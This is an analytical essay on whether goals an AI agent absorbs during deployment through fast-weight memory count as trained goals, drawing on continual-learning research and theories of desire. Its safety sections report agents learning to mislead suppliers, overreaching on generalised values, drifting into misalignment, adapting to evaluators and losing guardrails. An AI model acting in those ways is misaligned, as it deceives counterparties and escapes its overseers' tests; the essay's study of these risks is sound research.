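Changes made to an agent's weights during a session, whether through key-value binding, next-token prediction or reward, last only if the engineers keep the updated weights. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent handle the same long session, which opens with the employee's instruction to prefer low-emission suppliers. Both run the same inner loop on the same tokens, so they finish with identical fast weights. The engineers then reset one copy to its usual starting weights, W_0. They save the other copy's final weights, W_T, and start every later session from them.

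The next morning, another employee asks each copy to buy hinges and doesn't mention emissions. If the instruction changed the fast weights enough to guide purchases, the reset copy chooses a supplier by price, while the saved copy chooses the cleaner supplier. The saved copy's goal is no longer prompted, because nothing in its current input states or implies it. It fits the definition of a trained goal, unless the first session doesn't count as training.

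Saving the weights can't have changed what either copy did beforehand. Suppose that after both copies had bought the cleaner brackets for the same reason, the engineers tossed a coin to decide which copy to reset. If saving the weights makes a goal trained, the toss determined whether each copy's purchase came from a trained goal, even though the purchases were already over. Later events can affect how we describe the past, as when a novel turns out to be a writer's last. But the coin toss doesn't explain the purchases, just as being the last doesn't explain why the writer wrote the novel.

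A goal can also last beyond the session without being trained. The agent's software could save the employee's sentence in a text file and add it to the start of every new session. The preference would last as long as the file did, but it would be a prompted goal each time. Saved weights, however, may not preserve a preference for long. Even at a low forgetting rate, a Titans memory could lose most of the instruction while processing the first catalogue of the morning.

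### What "timing" can mean

Saying that an absorbed goal arises during use can mean that it arises after release, after safety evaluation, within a single session, or through an update that the outer loop prepared the model for. Usually all four are true, but some can be true without the others.

Whether a goal is trained doesn't depend on the release date. The engineers would get the same weights, W_T, whether they ran the session a day before release and shipped W_T to every customer or ran it a day after and sent W_T out as an update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers already update released models by collecting feedback, then fine-tuning, evaluating and deploying a new version. The fine-tuning is still training, even though an earlier version is in use.

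Safety evaluation gives people information about a model's weights. Developers may retrain or withdraw the model as a result, but a test that does not change the weights cannot turn one kind of goal into another. Whether a goal arises before or after evaluation therefore matters only for safety.

The session boundary is a more serious candidate, because a trained goal doesn't depend on the current input and the saved copy's goal has outlived the input it came from. But where a session ends is partly a matter of convention. Suppose one agent runs for a year without a break, and another runs in daily sessions with its fast weights saved every evening. If their attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, the main difference is that the second agent starts each morning with an empty attention window. The important question seems to be whether the goal still guides behaviour when nothing in the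 current input expresses it. That can happen late in a single long session, so the reset copy may have had such a goal for hours before the reset. In that case, saving the weights makes the goal last longer but doesn't change what kind of goal it is.

Finally, the outer loop trained the slow weights to work with fast weights that start at W_0 and change over one text. It did not prepare them for sessions that start at W_T. One could argue that an update is part of how a finished system reads if the outer loop prepared the slow weights for it, and otherwise changes the system itself, as training does. On this view, the saved copy's goal would count as trained from the second session onwards. But the classification would then depend on whether the developers had planned ahead. If they had run the outer loop on long chains of sessions, so that the slow weights learned to work with saved fast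 weights, the goal would no longer count as trained, even though the agent would buy the same hinges for the same reason.

Preparation has a clearer effect on whether the agent keeps working. When Di Nepi and colleagues let a Titans memory keep learning while the rest of the model was frozen, its scores barely changed at first and then slowly got worse.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning in context, which ends with the session, from learning that changes a system's parameters, which persists. The reset copy changed its weights but then lost the changes, so it doesn't fully fit either category.

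### Learning at many speeds

A more radical answer is that training and use differ only in degree. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), who include all three designers of Titans, defend this view in *Nested Learning*. They describe a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own data stream and *update frequency*, the number of updates per data point. After release, an ordinary transformer has only the two extremes. Its MLPs never update, so their frequency is zero, while attention computes its output afresh for every token, which the researchers treat as an infinite frequency. A TTT layer that updates once per chunk falls in between.

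Part of their argument is that ordinary training has the same form as writing to a fast-weight memory. Take a layer with weights W and input x, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One gradient step gives

W′ = W − ηδxᵀ

With the dot-product loss, storing a value v under a key k in a fast-weight matrix gives

W′ = W + ηvkᵀ

The two updates match if x is the key and −δ is the value. Behrouz and colleagues therefore regard ordinary training as filling a memory that links each input to the error it produced. On this view, pre-training is in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. They argue that training and use look separate only because current models don't transfer what their fast parts learn to their slow parts. Resetting the updated weights prevents that transfer, and saving them is a simple way to make it.

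They also propose a *continuum memory system*, a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. Suppose the purchasing agent has three of these MLPs, updating every 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million tokens. In a session of 300,000 tokens, the fastest updates 300 times, the middle one three times and the slowest not at all. The slowest first updates during the 34th session of that length, and the employee's 20-token instruction makes up one part in 500,000 of the text used for that update. As in TTT-E2E, the slowest MLP would probably learn the preference only if later text kept reflecting it.

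In one version of the design, the faster MLPs return to learned starting weights at the end of each context, while the slower ones keep their updated weights. Such an agent would combine the reset copy and the saved copy in one model. Its preference might be temporary in one MLP and lasting in another, so there might be no single answer to whether the agent as a whole had a trained goal.

This is a good argument against a sharp line between training and use, but it doesn't show that the difference is unimportant, just as day and night differ even though one gradually becomes the other. The equations also leave out where the values come from. In key-value binding they are a projection of the token, while in refusal training they are a score for the model's answer. Two updates can therefore have the same form and frequency but train the model to do different things.

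If pre-training is a kind of in-context learning, one could conclude that trained goals come from an enormous prompt, instead of concluding that absorbed goals are trained. Behrouz and colleagues also count ordinary attention as a form of learning, so their framework covers prompted goals too and gives absorbed goals no special status.

### What Hope can learn and retain

Behrouz and colleagues tested these ideas in a model called Hope, which puts a modified Titans memory in front of a continuum memory system. The matrices that produce keys and values are slow weights in Titans, but in Hope they are small memories that also learn during use. An early instruction could therefore be stored and also affect how the layer encodes later invoices. This makes the roles of slow and fast weights less distinct than in earlier designs, where slow weights determine what to store and fast weights hold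 it. The change also improves predictions. Making the value projection slow again raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.90, while removing the continuum memory system raised it to 13.04.

The continual learning tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, modified so that their MLPs updated at different intervals, then trained on 15 billion more tokens. The models learned to sort texts into categories that arrived over time, including 150 types of customer request. They were more accurate than unmodified Llama models that had the same amount of extra training but learned only from context. They also beat a method that protects important weights from change and one that relies on a separate learner.

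In another test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang from material in their context. When the languages came one after the other, the ordinary model's performance fell almost to its level from pre-training alone. Hope did better with each added level of memory. With three, it almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately.

Versions trained from scratch did better than Titans but recalled details less reliably than a transformer with full attention. The first two rows of the table are for models with 1.3 billion parameters.

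| Measure | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.92 | 15.60 | 14.39 |
| Average on language and common-sense tasks | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Extracting facts from web pages | 71.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Finding a random identifier in 16,000 tokens | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |

After fine-tuning for the BABILong benchmark, Hope kept performing well on texts of up to 10 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues warn that without this fine-tuning, the performance of all the small models they compared can drop significantly.

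These tests measure knowledge and skill. None of them gives a model an aim and checks whether the model still acts on that aim later, so they are better evidence for sense (b), a record of the instruction, than for sense (c), a disposition to follow it. Even for knowledge, Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity must lose some information to store more. A saved copy that handles a new session every day would have the same limit, and one employee's preference would compete for capacity with everything the agent read afterwards.

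### Goals that form after evaluation

Even if saving the weights does not change what kind of goal an agent has, it limits what a safety evaluation can reveal. Evaluators normally test the same fixed weights that users later receive. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), a talk first given in 2025, Chan points out that developers can't assume these results still hold once a model keeps changing, and that current evaluations cost too much to repeat constantly.

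A prompted goal also arises after evaluation, since users write their prompts later, but its effects don't build up from one session to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the state of a system after turn t of session s as z_{s,t}. The reset copy starts every session in the same state z_{s,0}, while the saved copy starts each session in the state where the previous one ended.

Suppose there are only ten possible sessions. An evaluator could run the reset copy through all ten and examine every state in which it can end a session. After five sessions, the saved copy could be in any of 100,000 (10⁵) states. The order of the sessions matters because each error-correcting update depends on what earlier updates stored. If a layer added its updates together, as plain linear attention does, the order would not matter and there would be only 2,002 possible states. The distinction between additive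 and error-correcting updates therefore affects safety testing as well as the classification of goals.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running learning systems through long simulated histories and using the results to forecast how deployed copies will change. They acknowledge this could fail if tiny differences between histories grow quickly, or if a system can settle into several stable patterns and the simulations reach only some of them. Chan adds that a model which learns while evaluators test it may adapt to the tests. One partial solution in the talk is to check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws both by day and by night, even after the laws change. The purchasing agent should choose the same supplier when the quotations arrive in a different order, whichever supplier it now prefers. Such a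 test can detect erratic behaviour without a list of correct purchases, but it can't detect a consistent preference for the wrong supplier.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state and evaluating it again if it moves further. A reset enforces such a limit at the end of each session. For a saved copy, the right measure of distance is hard to choose because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, as Vakada and colleagues showed with their trained biases. Mistakes are also harder to undo in weights than in text, because an engineer can delete a harmful note from a file but has no reliable way to remove one lesson from a network. Restoring W_0 would remove the emissions preference from the saved copy, along with everything else the copy had learned.

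### How lasting memory could change values

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) defines a continual learner as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The saved copy and the agent with the text file both fit this definition. The paper also counts effective learning within a very long context, though as a weaker form than lasting weight updates, so the reset copy may qualify too. The third part of the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways such an agent's values could change.

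The most direct risk of keeping the updated weights is that the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. Developers can choose their training material with safety in mind, but they have less control over what an agent encounters at work. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. A purchasing agent that learned from successful negotiations might become better at misleading suppliers, even if nobody asked it to.

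An agent may also reflect on its values and replace several of them with one broader principle. Suppose different employees have told the saved copy to prefer low emissions, recycled packaging and short delivery routes. It might conclude that the underlying aim is to minimise environmental harm, and start ordering fewer parts than the factory needs. The reset copy could reach the same conclusion during a session, but would lose that conclusion afterwards.

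Third, values can spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or weight updates. If every purchasing agent in the company started from W_T, one employee's preference would affect everyone's orders.

An agent can also come to apply its values very differently without any change to the values themselves. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) gives the example of an agent that is meant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and then concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems.

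The same could happen in purchasing. Suppose that making supplier A's brackets causes 2 kilograms of emissions and shipping them causes 3, while supplier B's cause 4 and 0.5. An agent that counts only manufacturing emissions chooses A. If it learns that shipping counts too, it chooses B, because B's total is 4.5 kilograms and A's is 5. The stored fact has changed what the agent does but not its aim of buying from the cleanest supplier, so a test that checked only whether the agent still valued low emissions would miss the change.

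Herd's argument concerns how long learning lasts, so it applies to text memories as well as to weights updated by gradient descent. In 2025, the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as reports of ChatGPT sessions in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and Herd called for controlled experiments. One commenter doubted that OpenAI was training separate weights for each user, because this would tie each user's sessions to particular machines and waste capacity. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changing the weights after release as a subject of research, while in-context learning and text memories were already widely used.

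### Whether changing models drift into misalignment

These arguments show that lasting updates could produce bad goals, but not that they usually do. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the *alignment drift hypothesis*, which holds that an AI system with good goals will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed, imperfect tests. The argument for it is adapted from thermodynamics. Only a small share of possible goals are good, so random changes are more likely to move a system away from good goals than towards them.

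Clymer and colleagues object that a misaligned system must hide its goals well to survive selection, which is also a narrow target. The hypothesis therefore needs some reason why changes would favour hidden bad goals over good ones, such as the bad ones being much more numerous. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents. Among other examples, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest.

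Their own small experiment was inconclusive. They fine-tuned models and gave them email scenarios in which following the law conflicted with self-preservation. LLaMA-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini gave more misaligned answers at first and then fewer. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, drift slowed over time because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest, but drift happened much sooner when few agents were stable to begin with.

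A commenter on their post argued that damage to a model's fine-tuning should make it behave more like the *base model*, the version from before developers trained it to act as an assistant, and that this would produce incoherent bad behaviour rather than a new goal. In an example from Chan's talk that fits this prediction, someone turned GPT-OSS-20B back into something like a base model just by training it on a small collection of web text. A saved purchasing agent that kept training on invoices might likewise get better at predicting invoices and worse at following instructions. It could then lose both the emissions preference and the trained disposition that made it act on the employee's request.

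The same commenter distinguished drift from learning the wrong thing. If developers reward an agent only for completing tasks and it stops caring about anything else, it has learned what they rewarded. The saved copy's preference for clean hinges is not drift either, because it came from an employee's instruction. So evidence that random changes do little harm is only weak reassurance about systems that learn from people's instructions and rewards. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, a 2026 study, found that updates during use can weaken safety behaviour learned in training.

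Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that better training of a model's character will make its values harder to override, and suggest that developers could repeat some of this training daily while an agent is in use. They also think it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can read. Lasting updates could help with safety, because developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared and the agent would retain the correction. If the weights were reset after each session, developers would have to put the correction in every prompt or change W_0 itself.

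## How theories of desire classify these goals

How long the purchasing agent continues to choose clean suppliers depends partly on whether engineers keep its updated weights. Whether the agent wants to choose them is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about what wanting requires.

A goal is trained if training produced it, and it is the system's own if the system itself wants the outcome and isn't just serving someone else's wish, as a thermostat does. A goal can have one of these properties without the other. A guide dog stops at kerbs because of its training, though it may want only a treat. Someone who agrees to water a neighbour's plants wants them to survive the week, and no training produced that want.

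Theories of desire are mainly about whether a goal is the system's own. They also bear on whether an absorbed goal counts as trained, because each theory treats some feature as essential to desire. If absorbed and trained goals have that feature and prompted goals lack it, that is a reason to group absorbed goals with trained ones.

### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In the simplest version, wanting an outcome means being disposed to bring it about, which would imply that people who stutter want to stutter. To avoid this implication, defenders often say that someone who wants an outcome is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to produce it.

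The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a related test for beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system's behavior: applying the laws of physics, assuming the system will work as designed, or working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and expecting it to act on them rationally. Dennett called the last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system really has those beliefs and desires if this method yields many reliable predictions that the others couldn't feasibly provide. The main argument for this view is that people already explain animals, machines and even plants this way, and any line between having desires and merely seeming to have them would be arbitrary.

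On such a theory, the learning rule and the timing of an update matter only if they make a preference more stable or extend it to more situations. If an agent trained with gradient ascent behaves exactly like one trained with gradient descent, the two want the same things. An agent whose software adds the employee's sentence to every session also wants the same things, if the software counts as part of the agent.

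Some writers on AI risk use "want" in a similar behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The purchasing agent would qualify if it asked for emissions figures missing from a catalogue and looked for another clean supplier when the first ran out of stock. Critics reply that a language model would pursue a different outcome just as persistently if someone changed the prompt, and that arguments about AI risk concern wants that people can't easily change or test.

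This reply suggests classifying absorbed goals by how they respond to new messages. The preference for clean suppliers behaves like a prompted goal if a new message can replace it, as it could replace a remembered instruction. If the preference survives contrary messages, perhaps because the agent has trained on hundreds of its own purchases, it behaves more like a trained goal. The test is imperfect because two models in the stock-trading experiments kept pursuing a prompted goal after their instructions changed.

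Even a stable preference may not be the agent's own. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that users set the goals of today's language model agents, so any desires attributed to these agents are "parasitic on explicit instructions". This applies to absorbed goals as much as to prompted ones. But developers set trained goals, so an outside origin doesn't distinguish trained goals from absorbed or prompted ones.

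Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute stable desires to it. One response they consider is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a session about chess produces an agent that wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. On this view, resetting the purchasing agent ends one agent and starts another, and the first may have wanted clean brackets for almost its whole existence. A goal could then be the agent's own without being trained.

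Frankish also applies Dennett's theory but attributes fewer desires to language models. Taking the intentional stance means attributing to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and language models have no needs. Frankish concludes that they have a single desire, to play a "chat game" of producing suitable replies, and that prompts only adjust the rules for a session. The instruction about emissions would be one of these adjustments, wherever the agent stored it.

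One of Frankish's supporting points is that language models don't update their inner architecture in response to their interactions. A model with fast weights does change its weights in response to interactions, but that doesn't give it needs. The purchasing agent's actions are a stronger reason to attribute more desires to it. Frankish attributes a wider range of desires to people because their words are connected with much else that they do, and an agent that places orders and returns faulty parts has at least some of these connections.

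All these views face the problem that the same behaviour can fit many goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs through a maze towards cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The purchasing agent might likewise want low emissions, suppliers with a green label, or whatever the employee would approve of. Testing whether it chooses a supplier with high emissions and a green label would help to distinguish these goals, but observers could always describe the goal more finely. Dennett advises attributing no more detail than the predictions require.

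Another objection comes from Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, described in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024). Radioman turns on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and can't give a reason. He is disposed to turn on radios but doesn't seem to want to. An agent could be disposed to choose clean suppliers in the same way.

### Wanting as a role inside the system

Functional theories define a desire by what it does inside the system. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account in which a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not any particular feeling accompanies it. The same desire can therefore lead to different actions when beliefs change. For example, an agent that wants low emissions changes supplier when it learns that another is cleaner.

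Desires also compete. Suppose the agent adds λ times the emissions to each supplier's price and chooses the lower total, so that λ is the amount it would pay to avoid a kilogram of emissions. Supplier A charges €100 and causes 5 kilograms of emissions, while supplier B charges €112 and causes 3. The agent chooses B if

112 + 3λ < 100 + 5λ

which is true when λ is above €6. If the instruction raises λ from €2 to €10, the agent switches from A to B. If B then raises its price to €125, λ would have to be above €12.50, so the agent goes back to A. A state that sets λ for many products does much of the work of a desire, because it combines with beliefs about emissions and competes with the desire for a low price.

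The record in the fast weights may instead work like a belief, if it only represents the fact that the employee asked for low emissions and the slow weights make the model act on that request. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. Beliefs are meant to match the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world comes to match them. If the employee never gave the instruction, the record is mistaken, but that would not make a desire for low emissions mistaken.

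On this account, the agent's underlying desire is to do what employees ask, and that desire came from training before release. Its desire for clean brackets is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *realizer desire*, a desire for something that would be an instance of what one wants for its own sake. An instruction in an ordinary prompt has the same role, so this theory classifies a remembered instruction as a prompted goal. The X-Maze agent is a clear example because its memory held only the instructions.

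Researchers could test this by giving the agent convincing evidence that the employee never mentioned emissions. The preference should disappear if it depends on a belief about the employee's request, and remain if the agent wants low emissions for their own sake. Researchers could run a similar test on the saved copy when a different employee orders hinges the next morning. An agent that only remembers the first employee's request has a reason to check whether that request applies to the new order.

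Updates that change the agent's choices directly, as training on its own purchases might, are more likely to produce a new desire. On this theory, the result would be a desire and not just a habit only if the agent responded to new information about emissions and weighed emissions against price.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect that theories requiring suitable internal states will be easier to apply to language models than Dennett's theory, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. A remaining objection is that states other than desires may also play this role. Some philosophers think that judging something to be good can move a person to act without a prior desire. Functionalists can respond by requiring more of a desire, such as a tendency to take pleasure in the outcome.

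That requirement would exclude many artificial systems. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) distinguishes affective desires, which are related to pleasure, from goal states, which many philosophers confuse with them. The purchasing agent could have a goal state directed at low emissions without an affective desire for them, whether the goal was trained, prompted or absorbed.

### Wanting as what drives reward learning

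Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) identifies three main views of what is essential to desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, and that it makes reward-based learning possible. A model with fast weights keeps learning during use, but this doesn't support classifying its absorbed goals as desires on the third view, because the inner loop doesn't provide reward-based learning.

An early version of this view appears in Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske distinguished what triggers a process from what set it up. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, but it has this effect because someone connected the thermostat to the heating. Dretske called the second kind of cause a *structuring cause* and thought that beliefs and desires explain behaviour in this way. Ludwig explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) that Dretske identified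 a desire for something with a tendency to learn whatever behaviour leads to it. If a bird wants tasty food and finds that red pellets are tasty, it learns to peck at them.

In 2004, Schroeder proposed that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He argued that a single dopamine-releasing system in the brain causes the actions, pleasures and some of the patterns of attention that people associate with desire. If so, desire can be identified with that system's role in learning, and the actions, pleasures and attention are only its effects. The theory need not count Radioman as wanting to turn on radios, because his disposition to do so need not involve treating them as rewards. It also explains how a tired parent can do less for a child without caring less about the child's welfare. The main objection is that the theory allows a creature unable to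 move or feel to have desires.

Updates based on prediction errors don't meet this standard. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the image classifier AlexNet to explain what they lack. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency because it learned to output "panda" when in a particular internal state, partly because that state occurs with pictures of pandas. But its outputs don't affect which picture it receives next, and its training method would ignore such effects if they existed. Butlin argues that agents need learning that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, so that they come to produce outputs because of what those outputs make possible later.

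One method with this property is *Q-learning*, in which a system estimates the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ reduces the value of later rewards.

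Suppose the purchasing agent must ask for missing emissions figures before it can buy the cleanest brackets, and only the purchase is rewarded, with a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. After the first session, the estimate for the purchase rises to 0.5 and the estimate for asking stays at 0. In the second session, asking leads to a purchase now valued at 0.5, so the estimate for asking rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The agent is learning to ask because asking makes a later reward possible. Next-token training on the same session would make the agent more likely to ask whether or not asking had helped.

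TTT-E2E is closer to an agent than AlexNet is, because the text it writes becomes part of its later input and training data. But Butlin also requires a way to evaluate sequences of outputs, which next-token training lacks. An agent that trains this way on its own purchases therefore doesn't meet that requirement, even if its preference becomes very stable.

Reward-driven updates can qualify, whether they happen before or after release. For example, a model rewarded for the final answer to a long solution can learn to write early steps that make later ones possible. A single choice between two suppliers is a weaker case because it resembles a *bandit problem*, in which actions bring different rewards but don't change the situation. Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve such problems as agents. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that use a model of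 their environment to look ahead can also do something one could reasonably call acting for reasons.

Butlin's and Schroeder's theories give different results when the reward comes from outside the system. One of Butlin's main examples of an agent is a system that learned to play Atari games from the score, which the game supplied. It counts as an agent because its learning was sensitive to the consequences of its actions. On Schroeder's theory, the system that has the desire must itself represent the outcome and use that representation to drive learning. If a separate program checks the emissions of each purchase and calculates the reward, the desire may belong to a larger system that includes the model, the scoring program and the training software. If the reward comes from majority voting, this larger system would want the model's answers to agree.

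The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected. Pober's revision of Schroeder's theory identifies desires with states of expectation, not with states that register reward once it arrives. In Pober's example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted them all along, because her reward system was already disposed to treat them as rewarding, whereas on Pober's she need not have wanted them until she came to expect the reward.

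Test-time reinforcement learning with GRPO doesn't require the model to learn to expect reward, because the training software calculates the baseline from each group of attempts. A system with a component that predicts reward would be a better candidate for having desires on Pober's theory.

Butlin's and Schroeder's accounts also differ on ordinary language models. Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent when its weights are frozen, because that training still explains its outputs. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to follow instructions, so a frozen model may have following instructions as a goal. A remembered instruction would then specify what the model should do to pursue that goal. Schroeder holds that a system has a lasting desire for an outcome only if representing that outcome would contribute to a reward signal in the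 system. An ordinary language model in use has no such signal, so even the goals it acquired in training would not be desires.

### What a state was selected to do

History-based theories hold that what a system wants depends essentially on its past. In Ruth Millikan's version of the action-based theory, a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action that satisfies it. On the usual account of biological functions, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. A damaged heart still has that function even if it can't pump, and a state that fails to produce action can similarly still be a desire.

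Appealing to function also solves a problem with defining desires as dispositions. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and this belief may make the player serve that way. The player is disposed to double-fault but doesn't want to. On Millikan's theory, this disposition isn't a desire, because causing double faults is not the function of such a belief.

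The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would behave like the original, but on these theories it would at first have no desires, because no learning or selection produced its internal states. Ludwig similarly objects to Dretske that if you were convinced someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain their behaviour by their reasons. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

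Weights copied from a trained system are a more practical case. The copy has done no learning of its own, but its weights have their values because of what the original learned. This distinguishes it from Swampman, whose equivalent would be weights that came out identical by chance. The distinction assumes that the relevant history belongs to the weights and not to a particular running program. If it belonged to the running program, hardly any language model in use would have goals, since companies run them as copies.

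Butlin also considers a system trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner. It may make the same choices, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it did not learn from the consequences of those choices. A copy of a reward-trained purchasing agent would therefore have a goal, but a system trained to imitate that agent would not, even if it placed identical orders.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's internal states functions, as natural selection does for organisms. Gradient descent doesn't change weights at random, but it preserves settings that reduce the loss. A TTT model has two training loops that could give its states functions. The inner loop preserves changes that improve key-value binding, so at most it could give the fast weights the function of binding keys to values, not the function of guiding purchases. This is clearer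 in the models trained with gradient ascent, because their inner updates oppose accurate binding but their outputs can be just as useful.

The outer loop is a better source of functions because it shapes how the model writes to its memory and uses what it reads. A record of this employee's instruction could have a function even though the instruction never appeared in outer-loop training. Similarly, when a chameleon matches a background that no chameleon has been on before, its new pattern has the function of matching because evolution selected the mechanism that produced it. If the outer loop trained the model only to predict text, the function of the record is to help with prediction. For the record to have the function of guiding purchases, training would have to favour memories that lead to the right actions. Even X-Maze only partly meets this condition, because later successes couldn't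 directly improve earlier writes to memory.

Selection by the outer loop is therefore not enough to make the preference for low emissions a trained goal. At most, it gives the agent a mechanism for following instructions, which would work equally well for an employee who wanted low prices. The same is true of a prompted goal, where training provides the tendency to follow instructions and the user provides their content. Training on the agent's own purchases doesn't make the preference a trained goal either, because it strengthens whatever choice the agent made, regardless of what the choice achieved.

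Saving the weights could affect whether the preference counts as a trained goal, depending on how the engineers decided which weights to save. Suppose they kept the weights only from sessions in which the purchases met the company's emissions target. The preference would then survive because of its effects, as a trait does under natural selection. From the second session onwards, it could reasonably be called a trained goal, even though no gradient step had been based on an evaluation of the purchases. If the engineers had decided by tossing a coin, the preference would have survived only by chance.

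But something can persist because of an effect that isn't its function. Butlin cites the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function. The engineers' choice is a better case of a function because they compare sessions by their results and keep the successful ones.

### Trained goals and the system's own goals

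Some philosophers add conditions that even a well-trained goal might not meet. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many who think satisfying desires contributes to welfare count only *genuine* desires, to exclude certain compulsions. If genuine desires require conscious experience, a system without consciousness could have trained desires but no genuine ones. Other philosophers regard the goals of guided missiles and thermostats as derivative because their designers chose them, unlike the goals that organisms set for themselves. By that standard, a trained goal may be no more the system's own than a prompted or absorbed one.

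The table shows how the main theories classify the purchasing agent's preference. "Trained" means that the preference belongs with goals trained before release, "prompted" means that it belongs with goals stated in the prompt, and "no goal" means that it isn't a desire for low emissions. "Own" means that the desire belongs to the agent. The last column is for comparison, because the preference there comes from an outside reward and so isn't an absorbed goal.

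| Theory | Remembered instruction | The same record in the saved copy | Choices changed by predicting its own purchases | Choices changed by outside reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Prompted, own for the session | Trained if it survives new instructions, own | Trained if it survives new instructions, own | Trained if it survives new instructions, own |
| Functional role | Prompted, own as part of following instructions | Prompted, own as part of following instructions | Trained and own if it responds to beliefs and competes with other desires, otherwise no goal | Trained and own if it responds to beliefs and competes with other desires, otherwise no goal |
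| Schroeder's reward learning | No goal | No goal | No goal | Trained, but may belong only to the larger system |
| Butlin's instrumental learning | Prompted, own if reward training taught the agent to follow instructions | Prompted, own if reward training taught the agent to follow instructions | No goal | Trained and own if learning covers sequences of actions |
| Selection history | Prompted, own if training selected memories for guiding action | Trained and own if engineers saved it for its effects, otherwise prompted | No goal | Trained, own |
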